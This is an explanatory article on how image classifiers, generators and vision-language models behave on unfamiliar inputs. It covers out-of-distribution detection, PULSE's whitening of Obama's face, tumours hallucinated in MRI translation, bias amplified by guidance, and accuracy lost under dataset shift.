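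### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

One remedy is to add a label for "something else" and train the network on examples of it. Nguyen and colleagues gave an ImageNet network a 1,001st category containing 9,000 fooling pictures. When they searched for new pictures that would fool the retrained network, its median confidence in them was 12%, down from 88% before retraining. But the same remedy failed for a network that classifies handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds of adding new fooling pictures.

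The retrained ImageNet network had learned to recognise the style of the pictures. It also classified as fooling images 45 of 70 recognisable images made with the same kind of formula. Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice.

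Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every label equal probability on noise, instead of adding a label. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on noise and from 80.0% to 32.7% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 photographs it hardly changed, at 76.1%. A stronger version of the training also reduced confidence on noise altered to mislead the network, but again had little effect on similar photographs.

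*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents confidence in the original labels from approaching 1 as inputs are scaled up without limit. This addresses the problem identified by Hein and colleagues' theorem, but does not ensure that the network will reject an unfamiliar photograph of normal brightness.

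Teaching a network to be uncertain can also make it worse at pictures it should recognise, such as the dog in a raincoat. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about other images. The network got better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar class, but its accuracy on altered pictures of the original ten classes fell by more than 10%.

Tuning a detector on examples of unfamiliar pictures can also make it look better than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, followed the common procedure of tuning detectors on half of an unfamiliar dataset and testing them on the other half. They then repeated the test on a dataset they had not used for tuning. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors, one that assigns a weight to each internal feature and one that needs no tuning.

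| Detector and test | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, tested on the same unfamiliar dataset | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Tuned, tested on a different unfamiliar dataset | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| No tuning | 89.1% | 80.8% |

Most of the apparent gain on ImageNet disappeared, and on CIFAR-100 the tuned detector performed worse than the untuned one. Lee and Kang conclude that tuning had mainly trained the detectors to recognise particular datasets. This is plausible, since networks can also tell large web collections apart with over 80% accuracy. The problem did not arise when the researchers adjusted only one number, using a separate dataset reserved for that purpose.

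## How image generators and vision-language models fill in what they expect

A classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels, even for an unfamiliar picture. An image generator can produce a much wider range of outputs because it sets every pixel, including those for which the input gives no evidence. It fills in those pixels with whatever was common in its training images.

### Many sharp pictures fit one blurred picture

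Shrinking a photograph from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 16 by 16 turns each block of 4,096 pixels into a single one. A huge number of sharp pictures shrink to the same 256 pixels, so no program can tell which of them was the original. At best it can work out which are more likely. Write y for the blurred picture and x for a sharp picture that might lie behind it. Bayes' rule, applied here to whole pictures instead of labels, gives

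P(x|y) ∝ P(y|x) P(x)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor, P(y|x), measures fit: it is high if x shrinks to y and close to zero if it does not. The second, P(x), is how common pictures like x are, which a generator learns from its training images. If two sharp pictures fit equally well, only the second factor separates them.

*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 80% of the pictures show dogs and 20% show cats. The pictures are blurred so heavily that a cat is at most twice as likely as a dog to produce any given blurred picture. Even for the most cat-like blurred picture, the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a dog and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a cat, so the probability of a dog is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds. A program that always draws the likelier animal will therefore draw a dog every time,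 and no cats will appear in the outputs even though they make up 20% of the inputs.

### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

The best-known dispute over this effect concerns a face-sharpening program described in *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). Earlier programs learned to minimise the average pixel-by-pixel difference between their output and the original. The best output by that measure is a blurry average of all the sharp faces that fit the input.

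PULSE instead searches through the faces another network, StyleGAN, can generate. StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face, and was trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. PULSE starts with a random list, shrinks the resulting face and compares it with the blurred input. It then adjusts the numbers 100 times to reduce the difference, which takes about five seconds. The numbers have to stay close to the range StyleGAN normally receives, because outside it the results often don't look like faces.

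PULSE's output matches the input when shrunk, but it may not look like the person in the photograph. Menon and colleagues showed several quite different faces that all shrink to the same input, and they warned that PULSE cannot identify anyone. Forty people rated the quality of PULSE's faces at 3.60 out of 5 on average, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs.

In June 2020 someone gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. The Verge reports in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t) tell us* (2020) that PULSE also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white. Menon and colleagues had tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a commonly used set of celebrity portraits that was unlikely to reveal the problem because almost 90% of its faces are white. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI,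 told The Verge that failing to test for this problem was negligent.

### Was the data or the method to blame?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, objected that bias does not come from data alone. According to Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), LeCun replied that he had meant only this case. Mario Klingemann, the artist who had trained his own models to avoid the dogs in Deep Dream's images, blamed the search method. He used the same StyleGAN model with his own search method and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama.

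FFHQ contains few Black faces. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues had people label 1,000 of its photographs by perceived race, and 69% were labeled white and 4% Black. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of StyleGAN's output in which 72.6% of the faces were white and 10.1% Black. The figures for Black faces differ, perhaps because the studies used different categories.

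Menon and colleagues also tested other explanations. Searching a different region of StyleGAN's inputs made no apparent difference, nor did trying many new random starting points. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of photographs of Black people, 83.4% of those of white people, and an even higher percentage for every other group, so failure to find matches could not be the main cause of the bias. The researchers concluded that the bias came mostly from StyleGAN. Their result for random starting points seems to contradict Klingemann's, but they give no counts and he posted only a few faces.

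Jalal and colleagues addressed the dispute by training one generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, and another on the reverse. For each generator, they took test photographs in the same proportions as its training data, shrank them to 8 by 8 pixels and restored them using two methods, PULSE and posterior sampling. Posterior sampling draws a picture at random according to its probability given the input. If the probability of a dog is two thirds, it draws a dog two thirds of the time and a cat the rest.

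| Training images | Method | Cats restored as dogs | Dogs restored as cats | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% dogs | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 | 111 |
| 80% dogs | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 | 129 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 | 124 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 | 165 |

Both sides were partly right. Reversing the training proportions reversed PULSE's errors, so the data determined which animal it got wrong more often. A different method using the same generator made the errors much more even, so the size of the imbalance also depended on the method.

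PULSE made fewer errors overall, which helps explain how ordinary testing can miss such a bias. But its totals, 111 and 124, are close to the 125 errors a program would make if it always drew the majority animal, whatever the input. Posterior sampling also has unequal error rates, because it makes similar numbers of errors on cats and dogs, and that number is a much larger fraction of the smaller group. With the generator trained mostly on dogs, it got 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs wrong.

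Jalal and colleagues also restored Obama's face by posterior sampling, and the result kept more of his features. That comparison is weaker evidence, because they used a different generator as well as a different method.

### Tumours that appear and disappear

A program can also add or remove something even when its input is sharp. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, studied networks that convert one kind of brain scan into another. Two common kinds, Flair and T1, come from recording the same slice of the brain with different MRI settings. A network that predicts the T1 image from the Flair image could remove the need for a second scan.

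Several such networks are generative adversarial networks (GANs), like StyleGAN. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as real. If none of the real T1 images contains a tumour, the discriminator can identify any image with a tumour as artificial, so training rewards the generator for removing it. If all the real images contain tumours, training rewards adding one to a healthy brain.

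Cohen and colleagues varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three models at each step, 33 in all.

- CycleGAN learns from unmatched collections of Flair and T1 images. A second generator has to convert each output back into the original scan, which is meant to keep the content intact.
- A conditional GAN learns from matched pairs, and its discriminator sees both images of a pair.
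- The third model has no discriminator. It also learns from pairs, and its loss (called L1) is the average difference between its output and the true T1 image at each pixel.

They then converted 300 new slices, 53% of which had tumours, and used a separate classifier to check each result for a visible tumour. With CycleGAN, the proportion classified as having tumours rose with the share of tumours in the T1 training images. The conditional GAN changed fewer diagnoses, but its pixel errors still varied with the training mix. The L1 model was the most consistent, and failed clearly only when it was trained without tumours and then given a scan that contained one. After training on tumour scans alone, it could still convert healthy brains, probably because even tumour scans show mostly healthy tissue.

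CycleGAN has to convert each image back, but this did not prevent the changes. The first generator can hide faint traces of the original in its output, and the second can use them to restore a tumour that a doctor can no longer see.

The experiment exaggerates CycleGAN's disadvantage, though. Its Flair training images were always half healthy, while the healthy share of its T1 images varied, so the two collections did not match at most steps. The paired models always had the same mix in both collections. The classifier was also only 80% accurate, but it probably failed to detect some real changes as well as indicating false ones. In some examples that it labelled correctly throughout, the tumour visibly shrank or grew with the share of tumour images in the training data. A later review, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), likewise describes paired training as more stable but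 still likely to produce some hallucinations. It suggests an extra loss term for areas that doctors have marked, so that the network is penalised directly for changing a tumour. Cohen and colleagues advise against using converted images for diagnosis, but do not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

### How a generator can exceed the proportions in its data

Restoring a picture and converting a scan both start from an image. Some generators that start only from random numbers or a written prompt just reproduce the mix in their training data. Maluleke and colleagues trained a version of StyleGAN on sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the faces were Black and the rest white. The proportions of Black and white faces it generated matched those in the training sets to within the margin of error.

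Truncation, a common way to improve the pictures, changed the mix. It moves the generator's internal numbers towards their average, which makes faces more typical and avoids many failures. For a generator trained on FFHQ, halving the distance from the average reduced the share of Black faces from 4% to 0%. Truncation favours whichever group is larger, so it increased the share of Black faces with the training set that was 80% Black. People still have a reason to use it, because viewers preferred the truncated faces 58.7% of the time in direct comparisons.

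Programs that generate pictures from text usually rely on a different technique, called guidance. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. With guidance, the model makes two predictions at every step, one using the prompt and one without it. The program then moves beyond the prompted prediction, away from the unprompted one. A number called the guidance scale, γ, sets how far it goes, and γ = 1 means no guidance. The usual account is that guidance aims at the distribution

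P(x|c)^γ P(x)^(1−γ)

where c is the prompt. Suppose that a prompt allows two versions of a picture, which the model would draw 70% and 30% of the time without guidance, and that the unprompted model draws them equally often. The second factor is then the same for both and cancels out. At γ = 3 the weights are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3³ = 0.027, so the common version's share is 0.343/0.370, or about 93%. A 70/30 split has become 93/7 without any change to the training data.

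The result depends heavily on the unprompted model. In terms of odds, the formula is

guided odds = prompted odds × (prompted odds / unprompted odds)^(γ−1)

so guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt makes more common than it would otherwise be. The table keeps the prompted share at 70% and γ at 3.

| Share of the version without a prompt | Share with guidance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 60% | 85% |
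| 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 44% |

In the last row, guidance turns the majority version into the minority, because the prompt had made it less common than usual.

### Why the formula is only a guide

In practice, guidance does not produce exactly this distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows this with an exactly solvable case in which each "picture" is a single number. The numbers follow a bell curve whose variance (a measure of spread) is 1 with the prompt and 2 without it. At γ = 3, the formula gives a variance of 0.5, but two standard ways of running a diffusion model give 0.39 and 0.25, so both lose more variety than the formula predicts.

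Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) also prove in *What does guidance do?* that guidance misses the intended distribution. In the cases they analyse, stronger guidance pushes outputs toward the edge of what fits the prompt, and if the model has any error, strong enough guidance pushes them outside that range. That fits the distorted pictures people get at very high guidance settings. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that, for one family of simple distributions, guidance makes outputs clearer examples of the prompt and less diverse.

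*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how guidance can exaggerate features and reduce variety at the same time. It assumes that the prompted model represents several distinct clusters of pictures, while the unprompted model represents only a rough average of them all. Under this assumption, guidance pushes each cluster further from the average, which exaggerates its distinctive features. It also draws the outputs towards the single picture the model would produce if it started from zeros instead of noise.

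They tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts that gave two versions about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. For each prompt, they used the same 512 starting noise samples at every guidance scale. The version that appeared in the zero-noise picture became more common as guidance increased, although the other never vanished. Raising each version's share to a power cannot explain this, because an even split stays even at any power. Guidance can therefore create a majority where the model had none, so a version can become the majority for reasons other than being common in the training data.

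### Measuring amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more lopsided than its training data. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated guidance's contribution by varying only the guidance scale. They asked text-to-image models for the face of a person in each of 33 occupations, at five guidance scales, and used another model to label the faces by gender. With FLUX.2, an occupation's highest and lowest shares of women across the five scales differed by 15.9 percentage points on average.

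They then compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations with known workforce statistics, using four wordings of the prompt. With FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases for occupations where most American workers are men, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases for occupations where most are women. With SD3, an older model, the figures were closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

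The odds formula suggests why, because guidance should increase the share of women only if the prompt produces a larger share than the model draws without a prompt. In the FLUX.2 results, guidance changed direction at about 63% women, from which Kim and colleagues infer that the unprompted model leans towards women. If the unprompted share is 63% and a prompt gives 55% women, the formula predicts that guidance at FLUX.2's default scale of 4 will reduce that 55% to 31%. When the researchers shifted the unprompted prediction towards men, the turning point moved to 50%, consistent with this explanation. Adjusting the unprompted prediction separately for each occupation cut the average variation from 15.9 to 8.4 points, with about the same image quality.

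Comparing a model's output with its training data is harder. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with LAION, the web collection it learned from. At first the model seemed to amplify the link between gender and occupation considerably. But training captions often state a person's gender, and the researchers' prompts did not. Once they accounted for such differences between captions and prompts, the amplification fell drastically.

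Suppose 75% of all training pictures of nurses show women, but captions tend to mention gender when the nurse is a man. Women might then make up 90% of the pictures captioned simply "nurse". A model that draws women 90% of the time for the prompt "nurse" matches those pictures exactly, but it appears to over-represent women by 15 percentage points when compared with all the nurse pictures.

This criticism does not apply to the guidance experiment, which kept the model and prompt the same and changed only the guidance scale. The two results are compatible. Comparing the wrong pictures can explain much of the gap between a dataset and a model's output, but guidance still shifts the proportions in a way one would not predict from the dataset alone.

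### Pictures of unusual things

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, can also rely on what is usual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this by generating pictures of 91 well-known animals (23 birds and 68 mammals), each with one extra leg, such as a three-legged bird or a five-legged dog. They made each picture in three sizes to check whether resolution mattered. When asked to count the legs in the resulting 273 images, the models of the time miscounted.

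The reasoning is the same as for a blurred face. Suppose the evidence a model extracts from a picture of a dog favours five legs over four by 20 to 1, but four-legged dogs were 1,000 times as common in training as five-legged ones. The combined odds are then 50 to 1 for four legs. Four would be the best answer for a picture drawn at random from the training data, but it is wrong if someone has deliberately added a fifth leg.

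Counting an ordinary dog's legs and recalling the usual number both give four, so a picture of a dog with an extra leg tests whether a model counts or recalls. The test does not show how the model came to expect four legs. Vision-language models learn from text as well as pictures, and Vo and colleagues point out that both would teach a model how many legs an animal has, so a wrong count may not result from a narrow sample of images.

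Similar tests exist for generators. Advertisements usually show clocks set to about ten past ten, and photographs of wine usually show a partly full glass. Asking for a clock at twenty-five past six, or a glass full to the brim, tests whether a generator follows the prompt or repeats the usual picture. Results on all these tests date quickly because developers can train on the cases that earlier models failed, so the leg counts from 2025 describe only the models of that year. Research on the underlying question continued in 2026, when *CounterCount* set out to diagnose how prior knowledge biases the way these models count.

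### What happens when the output becomes the input

A small preference for typical pictures can build up when a system repeatedly processes its own output, as happens with Deep Dream. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. One starting prompt, quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), described someone alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language.

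The researchers ran 700 such loops for 100 rounds each, with varied prompts and seven levels of randomness. The pictures ended up in 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) reports that the pictures quickly moved away from the original prompts. This still happened with more randomness, longer prompts, and other combinations of the four generators and four captioners tested.

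Some loops ran for up to 1,000 rounds. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched abruptly to a different stock subject several hundred rounds later.

Two fixed probabilities can produce much the same behaviour. Suppose that in each round an unusual picture has a 5% chance of turning into a stock one, and a stock picture has a 0.5% chance of turning back. One round changes little, but after 100 rounds about 91% of the pictures are stock ones, even if none was at the start. Stock pictures will still occasionally change into something else.

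Hintze attributes the result largely to the training images, because the stock subjects are things people like to photograph. That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. A short caption also discards most of a picture's detail, which forces the generator to fill in more, and guidance may strengthen the most typical version in every round. Separating these causes would require running the same loop with models trained on different photographs, and again with guidance turned off.

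Neither model was trained during the study's loops, although Fortune presents the study as evidence about what happens when AI systems train on their own output. The pictures became more alike only because each model repeatedly filled in what the other had left out.

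## How much accuracy is lost outside the sample, and why

A network can learn to tell two things apart only if some training images show one without the other. If they always appear together, it may rely on both or on the wrong one, which doesn't affect its accuracy until someone tests it on images from elsewhere.

### Things that always appear together

Suppose a classifier decides whether a picture shows a dumbbell. Let a be 1 if the picture contains a dumbbell and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for an arm. The classifier computes the score

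z = w₁a + w₂b − 3

and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the training set, someone is holding every dumbbell and no other picture shows an arm, so a = b in every image. The score then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, and so does the loss. These three pairs of weights have exactly the same training loss:

| Dumbbell weight w₁ | Arm weight w₂ | Held dumbbell | Dumbbell alone | Arm alone |
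|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 6 | 95% | 5% | 95% |

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent keeps them equal, because the slope of the loss is the same for each. The model may do worse on a dumbbell alone if the arm is easier to detect. For example, if the arm feature is 2 wherever the dumbbell feature is 1, the arm's weight grows twice as fast and its contribution to the score grows four times as fast. With the same total score, the model then gives a dumbbell alone a probability of only 14%.

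A few exceptions in the training set help only a little. With weights of 3 and 3, the loss on an image of a dumbbell alone is 0.69, but if only one training image in 1,000 is of this kind, such images add 0.0007 to the average loss.

This probably explains why the dumbbells that Mordvintsev and colleagues generated in 2015 came with muscular arms. They started with random noise and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's score for "dumbbell", while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in real photographs. They recommended such pictures as a way to check whether a network has learned the features that define an object. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but can be any colour or size.

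The pictures suggest that an arm in an image increased the network's score for "dumbbell". They do not show that the network would have missed a dumbbell on a rack, and the researchers did not report how many training images showed a dumbbell without an arm.

### Cows on beaches and animals at new cameras

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example of a commercial labelling service failing to recognise cows. For a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service's top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. In a third photograph, also at the water's edge, the service detected a "mammal" but not a cow.

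Researchers measured the effect using photographs from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by motion or heat. Each camera stays in one place, so its background barely changes, and a network can learn to associate that background with the animals most common there.

The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. The team trained a network on 13,553 images from ten locations. They tested it on images from those same locations on other days, and on images from nine new locations.

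| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out by hand-drawn box | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations, although the region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal halved the errors but did not reduce the ratio between the error rates at new and familiar locations, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the only cause. A cropped picture still contains some background, and its lighting, viewing angle and camera type also depend on the location.

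Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, where both species and backgrounds may be unfamiliar. Researchers still use the 2018 images to study this loss of accuracy. For example, *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a wildlife model on them and on pictures from the African savanna.

Changing the backgrounds during training gives more direct evidence that networks rely on them. In *PeRFception* (2022), a classifier trained on ordinary pictures of objects often relied on the background in outdoor scenes, while one trained with varied backgrounds relied on the object. Accuracy improved when each training image had a 50% chance of getting a new background, but not when every image got one. Real backgrounds also help identify objects, which may be why replacing all of them did not improve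 accuracy.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to match the original test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as ImageNet's, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions for checking them.

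Every model tested was less accurate on the new set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for only about one point either way.

One possible explanation was that developers had spent years adjusting their models to the original test images. In that case, newer models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Instead, the results followed a line with a slope slightly above 1:

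new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that was 10 points better on the original test was therefore about 11 points better on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. So a small difference in how people selected the photographs changed accuracy by more than 10 points.

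### Unusual angles and backgrounds

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected 50,000 images of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a model could not rely on the usual setting. Workers took the photographs with a phone app. The images cover 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Models' performance was 40–45% lower on these images than on other benchmarks.

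Part of that drop may come from how the researchers tested the models. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, suggests that ObjectNet's scenes may contain more objects than ImageNet's. If so, a classifier could name something that is in the picture and still be marked wrong. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes drawing boxes around ObjectNet's objects and testing detectors, which locate each object separately. One detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects, was 51.2 on the standard COCO photographs and 23.9 on ObjectNet. That gap is too large to dismiss, although the two sets differ in more than angle and background.

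*Objaverse* (2022) isolates the effect of viewing angle by using computer models of objects. Training data contains few views from unusual angles, such as a television seen from behind, because people rarely photograph them. *Objaverse* rendered each object from 12 random angles on a plain background and tested a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified 21.4% of the pictures correctly and recognised 43.9% of the objects from at least one angle. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that it recognised those objects from only about half the angles on average. It did not recognise the other 56% from any of the angles tested, so angle was not its only difficulty.

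### Household objects in poorer countries

For people using a recognition system, it matters more whether their homes resemble the training data than whether an object is upside down. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six systems, five of them commercial services, on photographs of 117 types of household object. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's income. The researchers counted an answer as correct if a human judge thought any of the system's top five labels fitted.

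The six systems' average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500 a month. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems described soap from a home in Nepal as food.

DeVries and colleagues see two likely causes in how people build datasets. The Flickr photographs in ImageNet and two other popular collections include too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Dataset makers usually search in English, and searching for the Hindi word for "wedding" finds pictures that look different. Some objects also appear in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

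The labels may exaggerate the gap. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its purpose, so pots used to keep food cool can appear under "refrigerators". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds a second label with the object's usual name, so a straw mat labelled "bed" is also labelled "straw mat". A system that answers "mat" is correct but does not match the original label. All the judges in the 2019 test were in the United States, which could also have affected the scores, although DeVries and colleagues thought the effect was very small.

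*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) tried to separate the possible causes. People compared 14,000 Dollar Street images with typical examples of the same object and recorded differences in pose, size, style and how much of the object was hidden.

### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, models were much more accurate on some of these tests. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of models trained on 5.4 billion images with text from the web. The table gives their accuracy at three sizes, measured by the number of weights in the part that processes images. The last column shows how much lower the largest model's error rate is than the smallest's. None of the models had extra training for these tests.

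| Test | 0.1 billion weights | 0.3 billion | 1.9 billion | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.4% | 83.5% | 85.4% | 32% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 71.7% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 30% |
| ObjectNet, 113 categories | 71.9% | 84.7% | 88.2% | 58% |
| ObjectNet, all 313 categories | 58.3% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 50% |
| Dollar Street | 52.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 21% |

The largest model scored 85.4% on the original ImageNet test and 80.2% on the rebuilt one, a loss of only 5.2 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older models predicts 74.6% on the rebuilt test, so this model did 5.6 points better than expected. On ObjectNet, the large drop seen in 2019 has mostly disappeared, but the 88.2% score there is not directly comparable with the ImageNet figure because choosing among 113 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000.

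Accuracy on Dollar Street improved least as the models grew. The dataset's labels may limit how high a model can score. The results are not broken down by income, so they do not show whether the gap between rich and poor homes has narrowed. They also cannot be compared with the 2019 results, which counted a model as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses.

General-purpose AI systems can now do many of the tasks that once needed a dedicated vision model. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. In visual recognition, the best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 77.0, compared with 98.9 for people. The researchers chose difficult benchmarks, so the score doesn't show how often the system misnames ordinary objects.

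The gaps were much larger for some specialist images. On microscope and pathology images, the best system scored 23.8, compared with 57.1 for a dedicated model and 82.0 for people. The systems could often find the relevant structures but struggled to name their exact type. Yet on a broader set of medical questions, GPT-6 Astra beat the dedicated model by 86.0 to 81.5. A shortage of finely labelled specialist images in the training data would explain this pattern, but Rasheed and colleagues did not measure what the training data contained.

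*AdaLoop* (2026) includes a visual puzzle test with one version inside the benchmark's training distribution and one outside it. Accuracy fell from 92.6% inside to 80.6% outside for GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. These models had no special training on the benchmark's puzzles, so the two versions may not match what was inside and outside their own training distributions. Their scores may have fallen because the outside version is harder.

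### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The improvement on photographic tests began with models like CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the best match.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated why it copes better with new test sets. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on the rebuilt test, while CLIP models lost about 6. A better model usually does better on every test, so Fang and colleagues compared each model with ImageNet models of the same ImageNet accuracy. They used a measure called effective robustness:

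effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from an ImageNet model

The Perception Encoder's 5.6 points above Recht and colleagues' line are an example. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's advantage.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Random subsets of the same data, in earlier studies | None |
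| Text during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier, trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet images | None |
| Wording of the label phrases | Over 100 combinations of wordings and settings | No real gain |
| CLIP's type of loss, which rewards matching pairs | Similar losses, used on ImageNet images without text | Little or none |
| A different mix of images | Flickr's YFCC collection instead of ImageNet | Clear gain |

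In the YFCC comparison, a network first learned from the images alone. It was then trained to classify them using labels found by searching the captions for category names, which worked for only 11% of the images. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The mix of images therefore matters most, and text helps mainly by making it easier to assemble a varied collection.

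This result does not show why the mix helps. Training on varied images may teach a network features that also work on unfamiliar images. Or a web collection may already contain the kinds of pictures used in the tests, in which case the test pictures are no longer outside the sample.

### Removing similar images

The best evidence that variety produces real generalisation comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION, a web collection, and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's categories. About 3.1% of the drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was more accurate on drawings closer to LAION images, classifying 69% of the near-duplicates correctly and 35% of the least similar drawings.

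The team combined 200 million LAION images with ImageNet's training set. For each drawing in the test, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely. They removed 8.3 million images in total and trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to reach about 14%, so the web-trained model's advantage shrank from about 36 points to about 31. On ObjectNet, the same procedure removed far fewer images, and accuracy fell only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

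### Removing a whole style

Removing the closest matches still left many other drawings in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that used a different method, found that at least 6.4% of the images left after removing matches for all the tests were renditions, meaning drawings, paintings or similar pictures.

This time they tried to remove the entire style. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only images it identified with high confidence, which left 57 million photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the tests, such as photographs in a test of drawings, and trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images each.

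| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

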